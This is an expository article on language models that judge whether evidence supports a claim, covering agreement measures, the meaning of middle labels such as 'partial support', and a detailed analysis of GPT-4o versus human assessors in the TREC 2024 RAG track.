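# Language models as judges of whether evidence supports a claim: reliability, calibration and the middle label

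## How a language model judges whether evidence supports a claim

A verifier, often called a judge, is a language model that grades whether a piece of text supports a claim. The claim may come from a chatbot's answer, a scientific manuscript, a legal brief or a social-media post, and the evidence may be a single quotation, a web page or a set of search results. Checking by hand is slow and expensive. In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) put the cost of checking one answer against one reference at about a dollar. Language models do it for far less, and researchers and companies now use them to score the citations in AI-written answers, audit reference lists, check public claims and supply rewards for training other models.

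The verifier usually outputs one label from a short list. Some schemes offer only "supported" and "not supported". Many add a middle label, such as "partially supported" or "not enough information", for cases that seem to fit neither.

### One claim, one passage, one verdict

One example is the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The evidence, a short biographical paragraph from Wikipedia, gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968), but not his age. A reader has to subtract the birth year from the release year and notice that his birthday falls before November. The result is 25, so the verdict is "supported".

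*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources, whose test later studies still use. A claim *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

That definition doesn't specify how confident the hearer must be or how much the hearer already knows. In another of their examples, the evidence lists the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes), and the claim is that the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader must already know that those three films make up the trilogy and must assume that the claim concerns the theatrical versions. Judging evidence "by itself" always involves some background knowledge, and annotators differ in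 how much they allow.

Whether evidence supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. Harrison was born in Liverpool, but the paragraph doesn't give his birthplace, so it does not support a claim that he was. If a misprint gave his birth year as 1944, the paragraph would support the false claim that he was 24. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately set factual accuracy aside. They treat the source as the reference and leave its quality to other methods of evaluation. The distinction has practical consequences in medicine. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that an outdated guideline can fully support a clinical claim, and that a claim can be correct even when the quotation beside it does not fully support it.

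This separation is hard for language models to maintain because they learned many facts in training and can answer from memory. When Yue and colleagues examined GPT-4's mistakes, they found cases in which the model had not based its verdict on the reference, and they suspected it had drawn on its own knowledge. Benchmarks can hide this problem. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers that were given only the claim. On ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims from social media, one of these classifiers reached an accuracy of 0.618, higher than every system that used retrieved documents. A high score on such a dataset is therefore weak proof that a verifier can judge support.

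Two related tasks are easily confused with judging whether evidence supports a claim. The first is checking that a cited paper exists, which is the job of the judging component in *CiteAudit* (2026). A real paper may still have nothing to do with the sentence that cites it. The second is tracing a model's output back to the training data that produced it, which is also called "attribution". In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call this contributive attribution. They distinguish it from corroborative attribution, which concerns sources that support a claim and is the kind verifiers deal with.

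### From an answer to a score

A verifier is usually one step in a longer procedure, and every step affects the final number. Zhang and colleagues give an unusually complete account of their procedure. They asked fourteen language models 222 synthetic questions about four clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told the models to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim.

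**Extracting the claim.** A program removes the citation markers and splits the answer into sentences, and a language model keeps those that contain at least one checkable clinical claim. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "He was 25 years old" cannot go to a verifier until a person or program has filled in who and when. Other systems, such as the legal audit in *GANDR* (2026), split sentences further and check each statement separately. Mistakes at this stage are hard to catch later. The lawyers who checked that tool labelled the claims as the tool had split them, so they could not detect any claims it had dropped.

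**Fetching the evidence.** In the clinical study, the evidence is the quotation, once a program has confirmed that it appears in the cited section. Elsewhere it is the full text of a cited page. In fact-checking, there may be no citation, so the system has to search for evidence first, and search failures then look like failures of judgment. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the retrieved documents with evidence that human annotators had picked, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points across models.

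**Prompting with label definitions.** The verifier in the clinical study receives the question, the claim and its quotations, and nothing else. The prompt defines four labels:

- fully supported, when the quotations back every point of the claim;
- partially supported, when they back some points and leave others;
- not supported, when they back none;
- contradicted, when they conflict with the claim.

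One answer recommended low-dose aspirin, 81 mg a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy, to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation covered the drug, the dose and the purpose but not the starting week, so the claim was partially supported. The same claim should get a 0 under the prompt in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). That prompt allows only 1 and 0, and 0 covers both facts the source contradicts and facts missing from it.

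A model can return different labels for the same input on different runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore sample three verdicts for each claim and take the majority, with further rounds to break ties. Leung and colleagues ask the model for a score and a written rationale. Some newer verifiers return a probability, and the user picks a cut-off, often 0.5, to turn it into a label.

The final step is to combine the labels into one figure, which depends a good deal on how partial support is counted. Zhang and colleagues report a strict rate, which counts only full support, and a lenient rate, which also counts partial support. Of 645 claims by the model claude-opus-5 that carried at least one genuine quotation, the verifier marked 244 as fully supported, 399 as partially supported and 2 as not supported. The strict rate for these claims is therefore 37.8%, and the lenient rate is 99.7%.

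Researchers have no agreed way to make that choice. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and counted 300 different evaluation metrics.

### Scoring the verifier itself

A verifier is only useful if its labels match those that careful people would give. To find out, researchers have people label a sample of claims and compare. The human label serves as the reference, although it can be wrong too. The comparison starts from a confusion matrix, a table that counts every combination of human label and verifier label. Here is an invented one for 100 claims:

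| | Verifier: supported | Verifier: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: supported** | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| **Human: not supported** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The two agree on 60 + 15 = 75 claims, so observed agreement is 0.75.

*Precision* is the share of the verifier's "supported" verdicts that match the human label, here 60 / 65, or 0.92. *Recall* is the share of claims with the human label "supported" that the verifier also marks as supported, here 60 / 80, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.83.

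*Cohen's kappa* corrects agreement for chance. Two raters who both use "supported" most of the time will often coincide even if neither reads the evidence. In the table the human uses that label for 80% of the claims and the verifier for 65%. If they assigned labels independently at those rates, they would agree on "supported" for 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.52 of the claims and on "not supported" for 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.07, which makes 0.59 in all. Kappa is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement:

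κ = (0.75 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) = 0.39

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would give.

A program that labels every claim "supported" without reading anything would agree with the human on 80 of these 100 claims, more often than the real verifier does. It would also have perfect recall and a higher F1, at 0.89. Its kappa would be 0, however, because kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

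The program also scores lower than the verifier on two other common measures. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported claims that a system accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. It is 0.75 for the verifier and 0.50 for the program. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual labels, and is 0.69 for the verifier and 0.44 for the program.

The table also shows which way the verifier tends to err, which none of these summaries shows. The verifier wrongly rejected 20 claims and wrongly accepted 5, so it errs towards strictness. Another verifier could also make 25 errors but wrongly reject 5 claims and wrongly accept 20. With a third label, the table has three rows and three columns, and each label has its own precision and recall.

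Precision and recall, which measure the verifier's performance in a confusion matrix, also have an older use in this field that can mislead. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) used the terms to measure how well search engines cite their sources. Human annotators audited four search engines that write answers with citations. Citation recall, the share of statements fully supported by their citations, was 51.5%. Citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they accompany, was 74.5%.

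### From entailment to prompted graders

The third label is older than today's language models. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), the corpus holds 570,000 pairs. Crowd workers saw an image caption and wrote a new sentence to fit each label. The later MultiNLI corpus used the same procedure with text from nine spoken and written sources.

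Fact-checking adopted the three-way scheme and changed its meaning somewhat. For *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators altered sentences from Wikipedia to produce 185,445 claims, then labelled each as supported, refuted or "not enough info". Their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss's kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two raters. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) stresses that a FEVER system has to find its evidence first, whereas an entailment system is given both sentences. The best early system gave both the right label and the right evidence for only 31.87% of claims. When Thorne and colleagues scored the label alone, the figure was 50.91%.

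Some tests use two labels instead of three. *TRUE* (2022), a collection of tests for factual consistency, reuses FEVER but merges refuted claims and claims without enough information into one class, "inconsistent". The test of Rashkin and colleagues also allows only yes or no.

Until about 2023, the usual automatic grader was a model trained on entailment data. Yue and colleagues then tried general chat models with written instructions. They returned to three labels: attributable, contradictory, and extrapolatory, the last for references that lack the information needed. GPT-4 correctly labeled about 85% of 242 examples from Microsoft's New Bing search engine. Its F1 score was 87 out of 100 for attributable claims but only 45 for contradictory ones. In one case it accepted a reported average salary of $131,930 when the reference gave $132,147, treating the two figures as close enough. About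 a fifth of its errors came from confusing the label definitions. New Bing ran on GPT-4, so the model was partly grading its own output, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge.

Earlier datasets used different labels, which made it hard to compare such graders fairly. In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) merged seven of these datasets into one binary task, attributable or not, with equal numbers of each label. Even a version of GPT-3.5 that they trained on more than 13,000 examples reached a macro-F1 of only about 80%.

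Their analysis of over 300 errors made by GPT-3.5 without that training is probably more useful in the long run than the score. Two thirds of the errors came from overlooked details or missed inferences. Another 26.8% arose because the human annotators had seen the whole web page, while the model had only an excerpt.

### Verifiers in 2026

GPT-3.5 and the first GPT-4 are long out of date, and today's verifiers are more varied. Some are small models with special training. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model that writes a short rationale before its verdict, which made it 20.6 points more accurate than the same model without a rationale. A newer type, the decision model, answers a closed question with a probability and generates no text. Other verifiers are large general-purpose models that are given a prompt but no extra training. These are the usual choice in fact-checking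 research, according to *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026). Some developers combine several models into a panel.

These types differ little in accuracy. LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark, contains 29,320 test claims from eleven datasets, and its leaderboard ranks systems by balanced accuracy. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report a score of 79.51 for a panel that their company, Genstrata, built from two decision models and one frontier model. The best single system on the leaderboard in mid-November 2026, a decision model, scored 79.45. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the frontier model alone scored 79.63 and the panel scored 80.00, a difference well within the margin of error.

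The datasets and measures behind these figures differ, so they don't show that verifiers have failed to improve since 2024. On the part of the benchmark drawn from ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists in many fields, the six leading systems all score between 59.0 and 60.6, where guessing would give 50. The best of the trained models that Li and colleagues tested on ExpertQA in 2024 had a macro-F1 of 61.8. Because models of such different ability score about the same, the limit is more likely to come from the human labels or the excerpts supplied as evidence than from the models.

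Price is also a poor guide to how well a model judges support. Leung and colleagues compared eight general models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 624 pairs of claim and citation, many with deliberate errors. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per verdict as the cheapest, but the models' F1 scores on factual support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, with overlapping confidence intervals.

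The choice of model often depends on the job. Auditing references requires speed and low cost. The tool in *RefVerifier* (2026) checks a whole scientific manuscript in a median of about eleven minutes, and it uses small models to reduce cost, although a larger one was more accurate. Legal work requires checking the exact page cited. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) assumes that the cited authority is real and tests whether the cited page supports the proposition, which is still difficult for models. When a verifier's verdicts are used as rewards to train another model, the verifier may have to grade an enormous number of claims, and the other model learns any systematic bias in the verifier's errors.

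## What "partial", "insufficient", "conflicting" and "uncertain" mean

A middle label on its own shows only that the verifier chose neither "supported" nor "not supported". At least six different conditions can lead to it:

- partial support: the evidence backs some parts of the claim and leaves others unbacked;
- overstatement: the evidence backs a weaker version of the claim;
- silence: the evidence contains nothing on the point;
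- conflict: some of the evidence supports the claim and some contradicts it;
- an unclear claim: the claim has several readings, or none that a reader can make out;
- an unsure verifier: the evidence may settle the matter, but the verifier (or a human annotator) can't tell how.

Each condition calls for a different response. A writer can cut the unsupported part of a claim, tone down an overstatement, look for a source if the claim has none, weigh conflicting sources, or reword an unclear claim. When the verifier is unsure, a second opinion is needed, and the claim may need no change. Researchers separate these conditions differently, though, so the same label can mean different things in two studies.

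### Partial support and overstatement

In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) had people check AI-written answers against news articles. Their instructions included the example claim that, as of 2021, India overtook China as the country with the largest population. This claim has three parts: India now has the largest population, the change had happened by 2021, and China had the largest population before that. If the articles report the change but give no date, they support the first and third parts but not the second.

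This counts as partial support under the scheme that Liu and colleagues used in their audit of search engines. The VeriTrail annotators had no such label and had to choose "insufficient evidence", which covers any claim with at least one unsupported part, as long as the articles refute no part and leave no conflict unresolved. Two readers using these different schemes could therefore agree on every fact and still report different labels.

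Now suppose the articles put the change in 2022. The VeriTrail annotators would choose "at least one part is refuted". The right label in the search-engine audit is less clear, because the study defines partial support in two ways. Its guidelines gave annotators six options for each citation: full support, partial support, no support, support combined with refutation, an unclear statement, and an article they could not open. Partial support there means that the rest of the statement is missing from the source, so a wrong date would count as support combined with refutation. The main text reports only full, partial and no support, and its definition of partial support allows the rest to be "missing or contradictory", so a wrong date would count as partial support.

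Partial support also depends on how much evidence the verifier is given at once. Liu and colleagues describe a sentence that lists two health benefits of cycling, better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol, with one citation for each. Each citation supports half the sentence, and together they support all of it. Their annotators therefore judged each citation separately and then the whole set. A system that checks only one citation at a time will mark this well-sourced sentence as partially supported.

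Sometimes no available citation can support a whole sentence. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) discusses an AI-written sentence saying that a network hub repeats everything it receives, whereas a switch can identify and direct traffic. The cited passage covers the hub, but nothing the system retrieved covers the switch, so the model must have supplied that half from memory. The annotators still treat the sentence as one that needs a citation, and they can add the citation number 0 to mark a fact without a source. They then rate the citations from 1 to 5. Xu and colleagues argue that such a sentence can never earn a 5, even with the best citation available, because the reader can't check all of it. The citation may even lend credibility to the half it doesn't cover, but removing it would be no better, because the whole sentence would then look unsourced.

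Overstatement is harder to place than partial support, because the claim may have no separate part that lacks backing. Haan (2025), in *SemanticCite*, presents a system that checks scientific citations with four labels: supported, partially supported, unsupported and uncertain. The examples for the last three labels are all overstatements:

| Claim | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise guarantees a 50% lower risk of cardiovascular disease | The reduction is up to 50% in some studies, and results vary | Partially supported |
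| Drinking coffee cures cancer | Compounds in coffee may lower the risk of certain cancers, but the evidence is inconclusive | Unsupported |
| Vitamin D prevents all cases of osteoporosis | Effectiveness varies with age, dosage and other factors | Uncertain |

The difference between the exercise and coffee labels could be a matter of degree, since "cures cancer" is much further from its source. The vitamin D label is harder to defend. Haan considers the case ambiguous because the claim is broad and the source is nuanced, but "all cases" is precise, and a source that reports varying effectiveness counts against it. "Unsupported" fits at least as well, since Haan's own definition of that label includes serious misrepresentation.

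A more useful test is whether the source contradicts the claim's stronger wording or only fails to support it. "Results vary" is incompatible with "guarantees", so the source contradicts that part of the exercise claim. If the source had only reported one trial with a 50% reduction, it would not have supported "guarantees", but it would not have contradicted it either.

### Silence and contradiction

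In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked the claims against Wikipedia and selected websites. Their verifier, gpt-4.1-nano, labeled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient". Under the prompt's rules, missing evidence never counts as refutation. The verifier can mark a claim "refuted" only if it finds a positive statement that is incompatible with it.

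The prompt illustrates the rule with the claim that a school was founded in 1920. If the evidence gives the founding year as 1850, the verdict is "refuted". If the evidence mentions only that the school is in Paris and offers art programs, the verdict is "insufficient". A program also checks the explanation of each "refuted" verdict for phrases such as "does not mention" and changes the verdict to "insufficient" when it finds one. It changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts.

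The main result of the study depends on this distinction. In a random sample of articles by gpt-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the verifier marked 68.4% of claims as supported, 30.5% as insufficient and 1.2% as refuted. A yes-or-no scheme would have put nearly 32% of the claims into one class, and readers could not have told whether the model was making false statements or writing about details that Wikipedia leaves out. The labels "no support" in the search-engine audit and "unsupported" in SemanticCite have this problem, since each covers both claims that the sources don't address and claims that they contradict.

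The LLMpedia rule, read literally, fails when a source is complete. Suppose the claim is that Gandhi won the Nobel Peace Prize and the evidence is a full list of the laureates. Gandhi's absence from the list shows that the claim is false, but the rule gives "insufficient". Metropolitansky and Larson also warn their annotators that a lack of evidence is not refutation, but they allow "refuted" when the articles strongly imply that a claim is false, which handles this case better.

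LLMpedia also uses "insufficient" both for claims that the evidence doesn't address and for claims it addresses only in part, so the undated report about India would fall here. Overstated claims can be labelled refuted, since the prompt lists "partly correct but overstated" among the types of error for refuted claims.

To test the verifier, Saeed and Razniewski drew 99 of its verdicts, 33 for each label, and asked a person whether each was right. The person agreed with 93.9% of the "insufficient" verdicts, 87.9% of the "supported" ones and 81.8% of the "refuted" ones. In a check of 30 verdicts based on other websites, "refuted" again had the lowest agreement, at 70.0%. Saeed and Razniewski explain that people and the verifier disagree most often over whether evidence contradicts a claim or fails to mention it.

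These figures are only a rough guide. The annotator saw each verdict before judging it, which tends to raise agreement. The published counts are also inconsistent. An agreement rate of 81.8% means the annotator confirmed 27 of the 33 "refuted" verdicts, but the study reports that the annotator gave that label to only 24 items in total.

An error that looks small in a balanced sample can also matter a great deal in the full data. The person rejected two of the 33 "insufficient" verdicts. If one of them should have been "refuted", the same error rate across all claims would raise the refuted share from 1.2% to about 2.1%.

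### Conflicting evidence, unclear claims and unsure verifiers

Evidence conflicts when, for example, one article names China as the most populous country and another names India. Metropolitansky and Larson told annotators to look for an explanation before using the "conflicting" label. If one article dates from 2020 and the other from 2021, the ranking may have changed in between, and the annotators could then treat the evidence as supporting or refuting the claim. They were not allowed to settle a conflict by trusting one publication more than another.

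The claim that India is larger than China is a harder case. One article reports that India has more people, and another reports that China has more land. This item fits two conditions. The evidence seems to conflict, because one article supports the claim and the other refutes it. The claim is also unclear, because "larger" can refer to population or area.

The claim is better described as unclear, because both articles can be right and replacing "larger" with "more populous" removes the problem. Rewording the claim would not reconcile two articles that name different countries as the most populous in the same year. The VeriTrail instructions put both cases under "conflicting evidence with no clear resolution". Annotators had a separate label for claims they could not understand at all. They used each of these two labels only 1.6% of the time.

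When a claim meets two definitions, the annotators follow a fixed order of priority. If the articles refute one part of a claim and conflict on another, the label is "refuted". The order makes the labels more consistent, but the final label doesn't show the conflict.

A verifier can be unsure about a claim that the evidence fully supports. Suppose the claim is that a drug's effect on death rates was statistically significant at the 5% level, and the source gives only a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.94 for the ratio of two groups' death rates. A reader trained in statistics knows that a ratio of 1 would mean no difference, sees that the interval excludes 1, and marks the claim as supported. A reader without that training can't tell, but "partially supported" would still be wrong because the source fully supports the claim.

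Metropolitansky and Larson record this kind of doubt separately from the label. An annotator who finds relevant evidence but can't decide whether it is strong enough must choose the more likely label and enter "TRUE" in a column headed "Uncertain". Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, was 0.68 on the 56% of claims for which none of the five annotators recorded any doubt, 0.38 on the remaining claims, and 0.49 overall. Recorded doubt is therefore a sign that a claim is difficult to label, although it may be difficult for any of several reasons.

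Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, also recorded doubt separately from support. They scored claims from Wikipedia biographies from −1 (fully refuted) to 1 (fully supported), and their human annotators could tick a box marked "I'm Uncertain", for instance when a source was too technical for them. Haan instead uses one label, "uncertain", for vague claims, thin evidence and unclear relations between claim and evidence. The system also returns a confidence score, but a user who sees "uncertain" still can't tell whether to rewrite the claim, find a better source or ask an expert.

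The table below compares how five schemes treat the six conditions. A dash means that the scheme has no specific rule for the condition.

| Condition | Liu and colleagues | Haan | Metropolitansky and Larson | Saeed and Razniewski | Walden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial support | Partial support | Partially supported | Insufficient | Insufficient | Between 0 and 1 |
| Overstatement | – | Partially supported, unsupported or uncertain | – | A type of "refuted" | – |
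| Silence | No support | Unsupported or uncertain | Insufficient | Insufficient | 0 |
| Conflict | Mixed support, or citations that contradict each other | – | Conflicting | – | 0 if balanced |
| Unclear claim | Unclear statement | Uncertain | Conflicting, or "don't understand" | – | – |
| Unsure verifier or annotator | – | Uncertain | Separate column | Separate confidence score | Separate checkbox |

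### Do the labels form an ordered scale?

Many evaluations treat labels as steps on a scale, with "supported" at the top, "partial" in the middle and "not supported" at the bottom. This is appealing because calling a partially supported claim "supported" seems a smaller mistake than calling an unsupported claim "supported". Turning the labels into numbers also lets researchers average them and give a verifier some credit for a label that is one step off.

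The argument holds only if all the labels measure a single quantity, the middle label lies between the two ends, and the distances between labels are known.

Partial support satisfies the first two fairly well. The claim about India would have full support if an article with the right date were added, and none if all the articles were removed. But this works only if the unbacked part is missing from the evidence. If the articles contradict the date, the whole claim is false, however many of its other parts are right. Overstatement also comes in degrees, but they measure how far a claim goes beyond its source, not the share of the claim that the source backs.

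Evidence that doesn't address the claim belongs at the bottom of a scale from "supported" to "not supported", but in the middle of a scale from "supported" to "refuted", so numbers from the two scales can't be compared directly.

Conflicting evidence breaks the first premise, because it involves two quantities: the strength of the evidence for the claim and the strength of the evidence against it. Suppose that each runs from 0 to 1. Full support is then (1, 0), refutation is (0, 1), silence is (0, 0) and an evenly balanced conflict is (1, 1). To get a single scale from −1 to 1, one can subtract the second number from the first:

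- silence: 0 − 0 = 0
- conflict: 1 − 1 = 0

On the scale that Walden and colleagues use, 0 means that the claim is neither supported nor refuted and is equally likely to be true or false. A claim that no source mentions therefore gets the same score as one that good sources disagree about.

Evidence that doesn't address a claim can also get a negative score on that scale. One example in the prompt pairs the claim that *Methane Momma* is a short film directed by Alain Rimbert with a sentence about Van Peebles recording a poem of that title. The sentence mentions no film or director. The example score is −0.7, which stands for a claim that must be false although parts of it are likely true. Under the LLMpedia rule, the verdict would probably be "insufficient". When GPT-4o-mini applied the prompt to claims from nearly 1,500 biographies, it made little use of the finer steps, and most scores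 fell near 0 or 1.

An unclear claim has no position on a scale until someone settles what it means, and a verifier can be unsure about a claim anywhere on the scale. Yet Haan says the four labels in SemanticCite have a "natural ordinal structure" and scores supported as 3, partially supported as 2, unsupported as 1 and uncertain as 0. The penalty for a mistake is the difference between the two scores, so labelling a sound citation "unsupported" carries a penalty of 2, while labelling it "uncertain" carries a penalty of 3. These penalties seem the wrong way round, because an "uncertain" label only calls for a person to look again, whereas an "unsupported" label calls for the writer to remove or replace a good citation.

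This choice has a large effect on the reported results. On about 110 test citations, the mid-sized model that Haan recommends chose the right label 66% of the time, but its weighted accuracy was 84%. The formula for weighted accuracy is

weighted accuracy = 1 − (total penalty) / (3 × number of citations)

A verifier that was always wrong by one step would score 67%. Haan concludes that most of the mistakes are near misses, but the two accuracy figures imply an average of about 1.5 steps per mistake. Mistakes spread evenly over all pairs of different labels would average about 1.7 steps, only slightly more. The reference labels came from another model, GPT-4.1, so both figures measure agreement with that model, not with people.

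Even when the labels are in the right order, the distances between them are a problem. Xu and colleagues tested two ways of turning Yue and colleagues' three labels into numbers, and measured how well each correlated with human ratings of citation quality. The strict version scores "attributable" as 1 and both "extrapolatory" and "contradictory" as 0. The relaxed version scores "extrapolatory" as 0.5 instead. With GPT-4o as the verifier, the correlations for single sentences were practically the same (0.449 strict, 0.450 relaxed). For whole answers, the correlation fell from 0.221 with the strict version to 0.128 with the relaxed one. The drop was similar with GPT-4-turbo.

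This is probably because "extrapolatory" covers both sources that partly support a claim and sources that don't address it, so in the relaxed version an irrelevant citation counts as much as one that backs most of a sentence. However, the human ratings also reflected unnecessary citations and source quality, so the comparison doesn't test support alone. For example, a rating of 4 out of 5 could mean that a relevant citation was missing or that an unnecessary one was included.

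## Evidence that verifiers overuse "partial support"

A verifier overuses a label when it chooses that label more often than people do on the same items. Measuring this requires a large set of claims that people and the verifier judge from the same evidence, using the same definitions. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of shared tests run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), produced such a set in 2024. The results appear in a short paper, *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), and a longer report by the same group, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025).

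### 6,742 pairs, judged twice

The track tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes an answer from retrieved passages and cites them sentence by sentence. The study covers 45 submitted systems and 36 topics, which come from Bing searches that call for a long answer. One example is how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships.

NIST trained human assessors to compare each sentence with the first passage it cited, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long, and to choose full, partial or no support. Under the guidelines, "no support" applies only when the passage is completely irrelevant and supports no part of the sentence.

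GPT-4o received almost the same definitions as the assessors and returned a label without an explanation. Because the budget was limited, the assessors and GPT-4o checked only the first citation for each sentence. Some sentences with two complementary sources therefore count as partially supported, but this applies equally to the assessors and GPT-4o.

On 22 of the topics the assessors worked from scratch, without seeing GPT-4o's labels. Thakur and colleagues report these totals for the 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage:

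| Label | Assessors | GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 2,752 | 3,110 | +358 |
| Partial support | 1,652 | 2,421 | +769 |
| No support | 2,338 | 1,211 | −1,127 |

GPT-4o chose "partial support" 47% more often than the assessors did, and "no support" only about half as often.

### Where the extra partial labels come from

The confusion matrix, unlike the totals, shows which pairs changed label, but Thakur and colleagues give it only as percentages of all pairs, rounded to one decimal place. The counts below come from multiplying each percentage by 6,742, then adjusting the result by at most two so that every row and column adds up to the published total. All nine counts convert back to the published percentages, but the rounding leaves each count uncertain by about three.

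| | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessor: full** | 2,051 | 600 | 101 | 2,752 |
| **Assessor: partial** | 661 | 803 | 188 | 1,652 |
| **Assessor: none** | 398 | 1,018 | 922 | 2,338 |
| **Total** | 3,110 | 2,421 | 1,211 | 6,742 |

The assessors and GPT-4o agree on 3,776 pairs, or 56%. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the same table, is 0.33.

The assessors agreed with GPT-4o least often when it chose "partial support". They chose the same label in only 33% of those cases, while they chose "no support" in 42% and "full support" in 25%. They agreed with 66% of GPT-4o's "full support" verdicts and 76% of its "no support" verdicts.

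The table also shows that the entire surplus of 769 "partial support" labels comes from the boundary with "no support". GPT-4o chose "partial support" for 1,018 pairs that the assessors had labelled "no support", and the reverse happened for only 188. Between partial and full support the disagreements nearly cancel out, with 661 pairs that GPT-4o rated higher than the assessors and 600 that it rated lower. GPT-4o therefore overuses the middle label mostly because it underuses "no support".

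In 42% of these cases, someone acting on the assessors' label instead would have looked for a different source rather than trimmed the sentence.

### Inflated scores, similar rankings

TREC turns the labels into scores by giving full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. *Weighted precision* is the average weight over the citations judged. *Weighted recall* is the total weight divided by the number of sentences, including those with no citation. Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first has partial support, the second has full support and the third cites nothing. Then

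weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5

Applied to all 6,742 pairs at once, the weights give these averages:

assessors: (2,752 + 0.5 × 1,652) / 6,742 = 0.53

GPT-4o: (3,110 + 0.5 × 2,421) / 6,742 = 0.64

About half of the gap of 0.11 comes from GPT-4o's additional partial labels and half from its additional full ones. The gap depends on how much credit partial support earns. With a weight of 0, the averages would be 0.41 and 0.46. With a weight of 1, they would be 0.65 and 0.82. (Using either weight amounts to merging the three labels into two, a remedy with problems of its own.)

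GPT-4o gave every one of the 45 systems a higher weighted precision than the assessors did. For the system that both ranked first, GPT-4o's score was 0.868 and the assessors' was 0.793. Raising every score changes the order very little, though, and Thakur and colleagues found that the two rankings of systems were close. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1. For weighted precision on the 22 topics, tau was 0.88, which means that, ties aside, the assessors and GPT-4o ordered about 94% of the pairs the same way. The lowest of the four tau values they report for whole systems, across both parts of the study, was 0.79.

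GPT-4o's ranking matches the assessors' much less closely for individual answers than for whole systems, because averaging over many answers removes a lot of noise. When each system's answer to each topic counts separately, tau for weighted precision drops to 0.47, so GPT-4o reversed the assessors' order for roughly a quarter of the pairs. A team could usually have relied on GPT-4o to choose between two systems on 22 topics, but GPT-4o's estimate of the fraction of sound citations would have been well above the assessors'.

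The rankings may match even better than the published figures suggest. One system, webis-manual, has a weighted precision of 0.70 according to GPT-4o and less than 0.15 according to the assessors, but the two scores apparently cover different amounts of text. The GPT-4o table lists an average of 14 sentences per answer for this system, while the assessors' table lists fewer than two.

### Who was right?

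Some of the assessors' labels, which have served as the reference so far, are plainly wrong. One assessor chose "no support" for a sentence saying that Swift's first Hollywood romance, with Joe Jonas, was age-appropriate because both were 19, although the passage gave both ages as 19 and called the romance "perfectly age-appropriate". Another assessor chose "full support" for a sentence about Harry Styles, although the excerpt printed in the report doesn't mention him. Thakur and colleagues think that assessors sometimes missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage and sometimes relied on what they already knew.

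GPT-4o made different mistakes. It failed to distinguish police from security specialists, and it sometimes chose "full support" because it overlooked the end of a sentence. It also chose "partial support" when the passage shared only a theme with the sentence and supported none of it, as one would expect from the lopsided lower boundary.

However, not every case at that boundary is an error by GPT-4o. One sentence said that Swift had become "less naive and more discerning" in romantic choices, and the passage quoted a source saying that "now she's way less naive". The assessor chose "no support" and GPT-4o chose "partial support". GPT-4o's label fits the written definitions better, because the passage supports part of the sentence and is not completely irrelevant.

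Thakur and colleagues sampled about 15 disagreements between GPT-4o and the human assessors from each topic, 537 in all, and had an independent person judge them. On topics where the assessors had worked from scratch, this judge agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the assessor in 31%. In the remaining 18%, the judge chose the label that neither had used. Thakur and colleagues conclude that language models can be a reliable alternative to people for this task.

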